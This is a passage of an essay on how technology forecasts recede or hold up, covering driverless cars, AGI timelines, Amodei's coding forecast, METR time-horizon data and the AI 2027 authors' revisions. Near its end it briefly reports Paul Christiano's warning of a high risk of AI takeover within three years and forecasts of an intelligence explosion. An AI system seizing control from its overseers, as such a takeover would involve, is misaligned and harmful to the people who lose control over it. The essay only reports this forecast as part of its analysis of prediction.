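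The delays to driverless cars resemble the Friedman Unit in structure, though neither Black nor anyone else seems to have measured them that way. The Australian economist John Quiggin came close to making the comparison in *Hits and Misses* (2019), a tally of his own predictions. He said that his record was still far better than that of the pundits who "continued claiming imminent victory" in Iraq for years. The first commenter asked about self-driving cars, which Quiggin had been optimistic about, and noted that General Motors had six months left to mass-produce the cars without steering wheels that it had promised.

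In February 2020, Quiggin conceded in *Driving across the uncanny valley* (John Q 2020) that delays after several fatal crashes had been enough "to falsify my predictions". He still thought that removing the safety driver was the crucial step, and that larger areas and worse weather would follow gradually. In December 2021, in *Getting it wrong on self-driving vehicles* (John Q 2021), he called his earlier enthusiasm "massively premature". He blamed wishful thinking, among other things, since he was approaching the age at which he might need such a car, and admitted to defending his positions too tenaciously. Although his dates were wrong, his 2020 account of how the technology would spread has held up well.

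Brooks goes further. In 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars and other technologies, and he has scored them in public every year since. But a discussion of his *2026 Predictions Scorecard* quotes him as saying that the common understanding of "self driving cars" had changed in those eight years. Two readers in the discussion disagreed about whether his original predictions had been about Level 4 or Level 5.

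Long-range forecasts have sometimes been more accurate than "next year". In 2013 an audience in London asked the robocar writer Brad Templeton when driverless taxis would reach the city. He answered, partly as a joke, 22 June 2026. *On Making an impossibly accurate prediction on robocars* (2026), written as the day approached, calls the answer "impossibly spot on" because three companies were waiting for regulators' permission to start. That is generous, since London was still only on Waymo's list of planned cities in December. But Templeton's 13-year forecast was closer than most of the dates Musk gave for the following year.

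## AI timelines: which forecasts recede and which do not

Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) are harder to check than forecasts of driverless taxis, because forecasters don't agree on what counts as AGI. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, requires AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI", meaning a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. The skeptic Yarrow Bouchard also requires AGI to be as reliable as a person and to learn from as few examples. When a predicted date passes, the forecaster can therefore loosen the definition and claim AGI has arrived, or tighten it and set a later date.

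The meaning of "AI" has shifted in a similar way. Karpf (2026), in *A few notes on the state of AI right now*, recalls an old saying that people call whatever computers can already do "machine learning" and whatever they can't do yet "artificial intelligence", a definition under which AI can never arrive. Karpf thinks the distinction disappeared around 2022, when all machine learning became "AI", which suits the companies selling it.

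### Twenty years away since 1960

In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, forecast that machines would be able to do all human intellectual work within 20 years. For their 2012 study *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third placed it 15 to 25 years in the future, regardless of when the prediction was made.

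That looks like a Friedman Unit about 20 years long. But the predictions came from many people, so the clustering doesn't show that any one of them kept moving their date. Published predictions also overrepresent people who expect AI soon, since someone who expects it in 200 years has less reason to write about it. The study also wrongly reported that experts and non-experts made much the same predictions. Katja Grace of AI Impacts later traced this finding to a spreadsheet mistake, which Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged. A prediction made in 2012 that fits the cluster would be for a year between 2027 and 2037, so it hasn't failed yet.

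Nobody appears to have applied the term "Friedman Unit" to AGI forecasts in print. Yudkowsky's 2007 post came closest, but it was about futurism in general. The usual joke is that AGI is a decade away and always will be. In an argument about it with rwaksmunski on the forum Hacker News, gjm11 replied that people had not been saying "10 years" for ages. gjm11's examples included Simon's 20 years and a 1961 remark by Marvin Minsky, then 33, that machines might surpass us "within our lifetimes".

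A more damaging complaint, which applies only to Amodei, is that his forecast has receded. In the summer of 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that human-level AI of a sort could be two or three years away. In early 2025 he was still saying two or three years, and critics compared him with Musk. He also had a financial interest in short timelines, because a company raising billions of dollars benefits when investors think AGI is close.

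Those two statements alone give a slope of 1, but they describe different events. In 2023 Amodei was describing a model that would seem like a well-educated person over an hour's conversation, a much lower bar than a Nobel Prize. In March 2025 Anthropic also replaced the moving interval with a calendar date, saying it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. The date had moved about 11 months past the middle of the 2023 range in 19 months, a slope of roughly 0.6.

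### "90 percent of the code"

Amodei made his best-known short-range forecast the same month, at the Council on Foreign Relations. He said of AI writing 90 percent of the code, "I think we'll be there in three to six months", and added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it. The deadline for the 90 percent forecast fell between June and September 2025. He didn't say whose code he meant, but if he meant everyone's, the forecast clearly failed.

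Amodei then narrowed the forecast. In September 2025 he said that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, was writing "70, 80, 90%" of the company's code. In October he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90 percent of all Anthropic's code, he said it was true "on many teams", though "not uniformly".

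Even the narrower claim was probably false. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, estimated that AI wrote about half of the code that Anthropic's staff merged into shared codebases. A minority of teams had reached 90 percent. Counting scripts that people run once and throw away would bring the company's share closer to 90 percent, but few listeners would have understood him that way. The estimate is informed guesswork, based partly on private conversations with employees.

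Redwood Research read the original forecast as applying only to Anthropic and giving about a 65 percent chance of success within six months. Even on that charitable reading, the forecast's Brier score is 0.845, worse than the 0.5 that a forecast of 50 percent would have scored. Redwood guessed in its post that the real wait would be nine to fifteen months.

That guess held up fairly well. The technology writer John Gruber revisited it in Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) on 13 March 2026, a year after the forecast. He had expected to laugh at it, but concluded that Amodei "wasn't exactly right" and that AI might well be generating 90 percent of new code by then, or more. He thought much of that code was for apps and services that nobody would otherwise have written, so human programmers might be writing about as much as before. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies.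 The share across the industry is harder to state because it depends on whether one counts merged code, throwaway scripts or the extra programs.

Amodei therefore got the timing wrong by a factor of about two or three, and for a while he claimed more than was true. But he said his forecast had already come true, whereas Friedman asked for more time.

### Forecasts that were too slow

Most forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that the public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders somewhat overestimated it, and Todd found that their "six months" usually meant six to 18 months.

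| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solving a famous open math problem | AI researchers: about 2054 | Apparently September 2026 |

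The last forecast is the median answer from a December 2024 survey that asked more than 1,000 AI researchers about problems such as the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar reward. AI appears to have solved one of these, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, about 28 years before the forecast date, though formal validation could take several years. Todd had given such an event a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027.

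Todd scored forecasts for a period when AI progress sped up, and those forecasts covered benchmarks and revenue rather than AGI. Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks their time horizon, which is the length of the tasks a model completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. METR (2026) estimated in January that the doubling time since 2023 was about 131 days. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or 110 days. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

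This kind of separate evidence can justify keeping a forecast interval short, and Friedman had nothing like it. But it is hard to convert into a date for AGI. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted they did not know what time horizon would let AI replace software engineers, or whether any finite horizon would. The tasks also have answers that a computer can check, and progress is slower on work that takes judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

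Forecasters can also overcorrect. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, guessed that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Weeks later, a new model scored about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours instead. November's figure of 27 hours is much closer to Cotra's original guess, although the change to harder tasks makes the comparison uncertain.

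### Forecasters who moved both ways

A rolling deadline only moves later, but a forecaster who responds to evidence should sometimes move a date earlier. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* charts the revisions of 15 people and groups, including Amodei, Todd and Cotra. The most detailed record is that of Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland. With three others, they wrote *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario of how AI might surpass people. The table gives Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates for AGI, as listed in AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The last row applies a later revision of about a year and a half.

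| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

The slope of Kokotajlo's AGI forecast has varied widely. Between 2018 and 2022, his date moved more than 40 years earlier. It then stayed the same for two years, so the time remaining shrank. During 2025 it moved from 2027 to the end of 2030, a slope of about 3.4, much steeper than Friedman's. Someone who looked only at that year would have concluded that AGI was receding fast.

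Newspapers reported that he had pushed back his AGI forecast. The medians had moved later, but the newspapers exaggerated the delay. As AI Futures Project complained, several articles compared the group's old most likely year, 2027, with its new median. A distribution with a long tail of late dates has a median later than its most likely year, so part of the apparent delay came from comparing two different statistics.

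The forecasts then moved back to earlier dates. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found progress running at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario, and they later raised that figure to 75 percent. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved their dates earlier in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* because coding agents had improved faster than they expected. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, subtitled *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as the point at which a company would rather keep its AI and fire all its human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI.

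The main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the speedup. Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold. Three months earlier, the chance of that was less than 4 percent under even their most aggressive model. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the strongest reason for the latest move. METR also said that much of that evidence could be read in several ways.

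Patel has moved his dates earlier as well. In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he gave even odds that AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and that it could learn on the job as well as a person by 2032. He thought AI's inability to learn from experience would keep it from replacing most office workers. In November 2026, he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he now expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. AI's success in mathematics was a major reason.

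In the 2025 essay Patel also argued that AGI was likely to come either this decade or much later, because companies can't keep multiplying their computing power after about 2030. If he is right, the chance of AGI arriving in a given year, if it hasn't already, will fall, and a forecaster still waiting in the 2030s should predict a longer wait than before.

### Why AGI can recede while milestones fall

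In *The AI Progress Paradox* (Second Thoughts, 2023), the programmer Steve Newman argued that some forecasts recede because people discover the full size of a problem only as they solve parts of it. Engineers can't learn how windblown trash confuses a self-driving car until the car can stay in its lane, and they won't encounter many fire scenes until it can deal with trash. The estimate of the remaining work can therefore grow as fast as the work gets done.

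The same process explains why people can move the goalposts for AI without being dishonest. Researchers once assumed that a computer would have to think to play chess. Then programmers built good chess programs that plainly didn't think, and people learned that chess had been a poor test. Newman thought people had learned something similar from GPT-4's high marks on a biology exam, since the model seemed to combine vast knowledge with shallow reasoning.

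This argument can be used to explain away any success after the fact. Newman mostly avoided that by specifying the kind of task AI had succeeded at up to then, one that a qualified person could do in a few minutes without background knowledge or revision. He didn't expect larger language models alone to manage long, open-ended creative work. AI's 27-hour tasks and new mathematical proofs have since gone well beyond his description, while its poor results on judgment fit it better. He also warned that estimates based on current abilities would always tend to be optimistic. That may still be true for AGI, but the estimates for the milestones in Todd's table were too pessimistic.

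### Skeptics and their moving tests

Skeptics can renew a claim in the same way. They say that AI can't do some task, and when it does, they name another. Such a claim has no deadline, so it fails only when AI performs the task. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, Google's former head, forecast that AI would soon solve major open problems in mathematics, which the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy". Marcus was proved wrong within about 15 months. Skeptics can avoid moving the target by listing the tasks in advance. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* names six obstacles, including learning on the job, learning from video and reliability, and says that language models have made no progress on any of them. That is too strong for reliability, since a model needs it to finish a day-long task, but readers can check each item.

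In *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, Bouchard (2025) also defined the target in advance and put the chance of reaching it within seven years below 0.1 percent. He argued that benchmarks favor tasks that software can grade, that companies were getting little value from AI, and that agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) were bad and unlikely to improve quickly. Early results supported some of this. In one METR study, programmers who used an AI assistant took longer to finish their work.

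Bouchard also cited failed forecasts. Amodei's 90 percent forecast for coding had missed its date and turned out "dead wrong", and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had predicted in 2016 that AI would replace radiologists by 2021. *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Hinton has since admitted that his job predictions were wrong. Bouchard went on to argue that people should doubt claims of AI going far beyond coding. Gruber gave his verdict on Amodei's forecast only five months later.

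Results from 2026 count against several of the essay's other claims. Bouchard wrote that language models had never produced a novel scientific discovery or theoretical insight, but by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics. Agents also improved rapidly. Bouchard had written that, judged by their economic usefulness, it was nearly true that language models "can do almost nothing", which is hard to reconcile with $100 billion in annualized revenue. Bouchard's point about automatic grading has held up better, because models still do worse than people where nobody can easily check the answer. No system yet meets all four of Bouchard's requirements.

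The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objected mainly to Bouchard's confidence. He replied that a description of today's language models would have sounded absurd in 2018, yet they took only seven years to develop from a few obscure papers. Bouchard answered that after seven years they still weren't AGI. That is a fair reply to the analogy, but it doesn't justify putting the probability of AGI by 2032 at 0.1 percent. If the results of 2026 were 20 times as likely in a world where AGI arrives by 2032 as in one where it doesn't, that probability should rise to about 2 percent. Bouchard could still call that very unlikely.

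### Forecasts still to be checked

Cotra's forecast is due first. In early 2026, Cotra gave a 10 percent chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of the year. The test was whether firing every human on the technical staff would slow progress by only 25 percent. In November, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argued that Anthropic had already passed a lower threshold it had set for itself, which was progress at twice the earlier rate.

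Anthropic predicted powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027, and that date is almost here. In late 2025, Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance that the prediction would come true at about 6 percent. If it doesn't, Anthropic can admit the miss, name a new date or claim that a weaker system counts, as Amodei did with his forecast about code.

Other current forecasts give much later dates. In a debate on Patel's podcast on 27 November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation. He also gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would produce systems better than any human expert before 2029. His Brier score on that second forecast will be 1.28 if this happens and 0.08 if it doesn't.

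Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, told an audience in Toronto the same month that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", which means by November 2029. "High" could mean 10 percent or 60, so if no takeover happens by then, nobody will be able to say how wrong he was.
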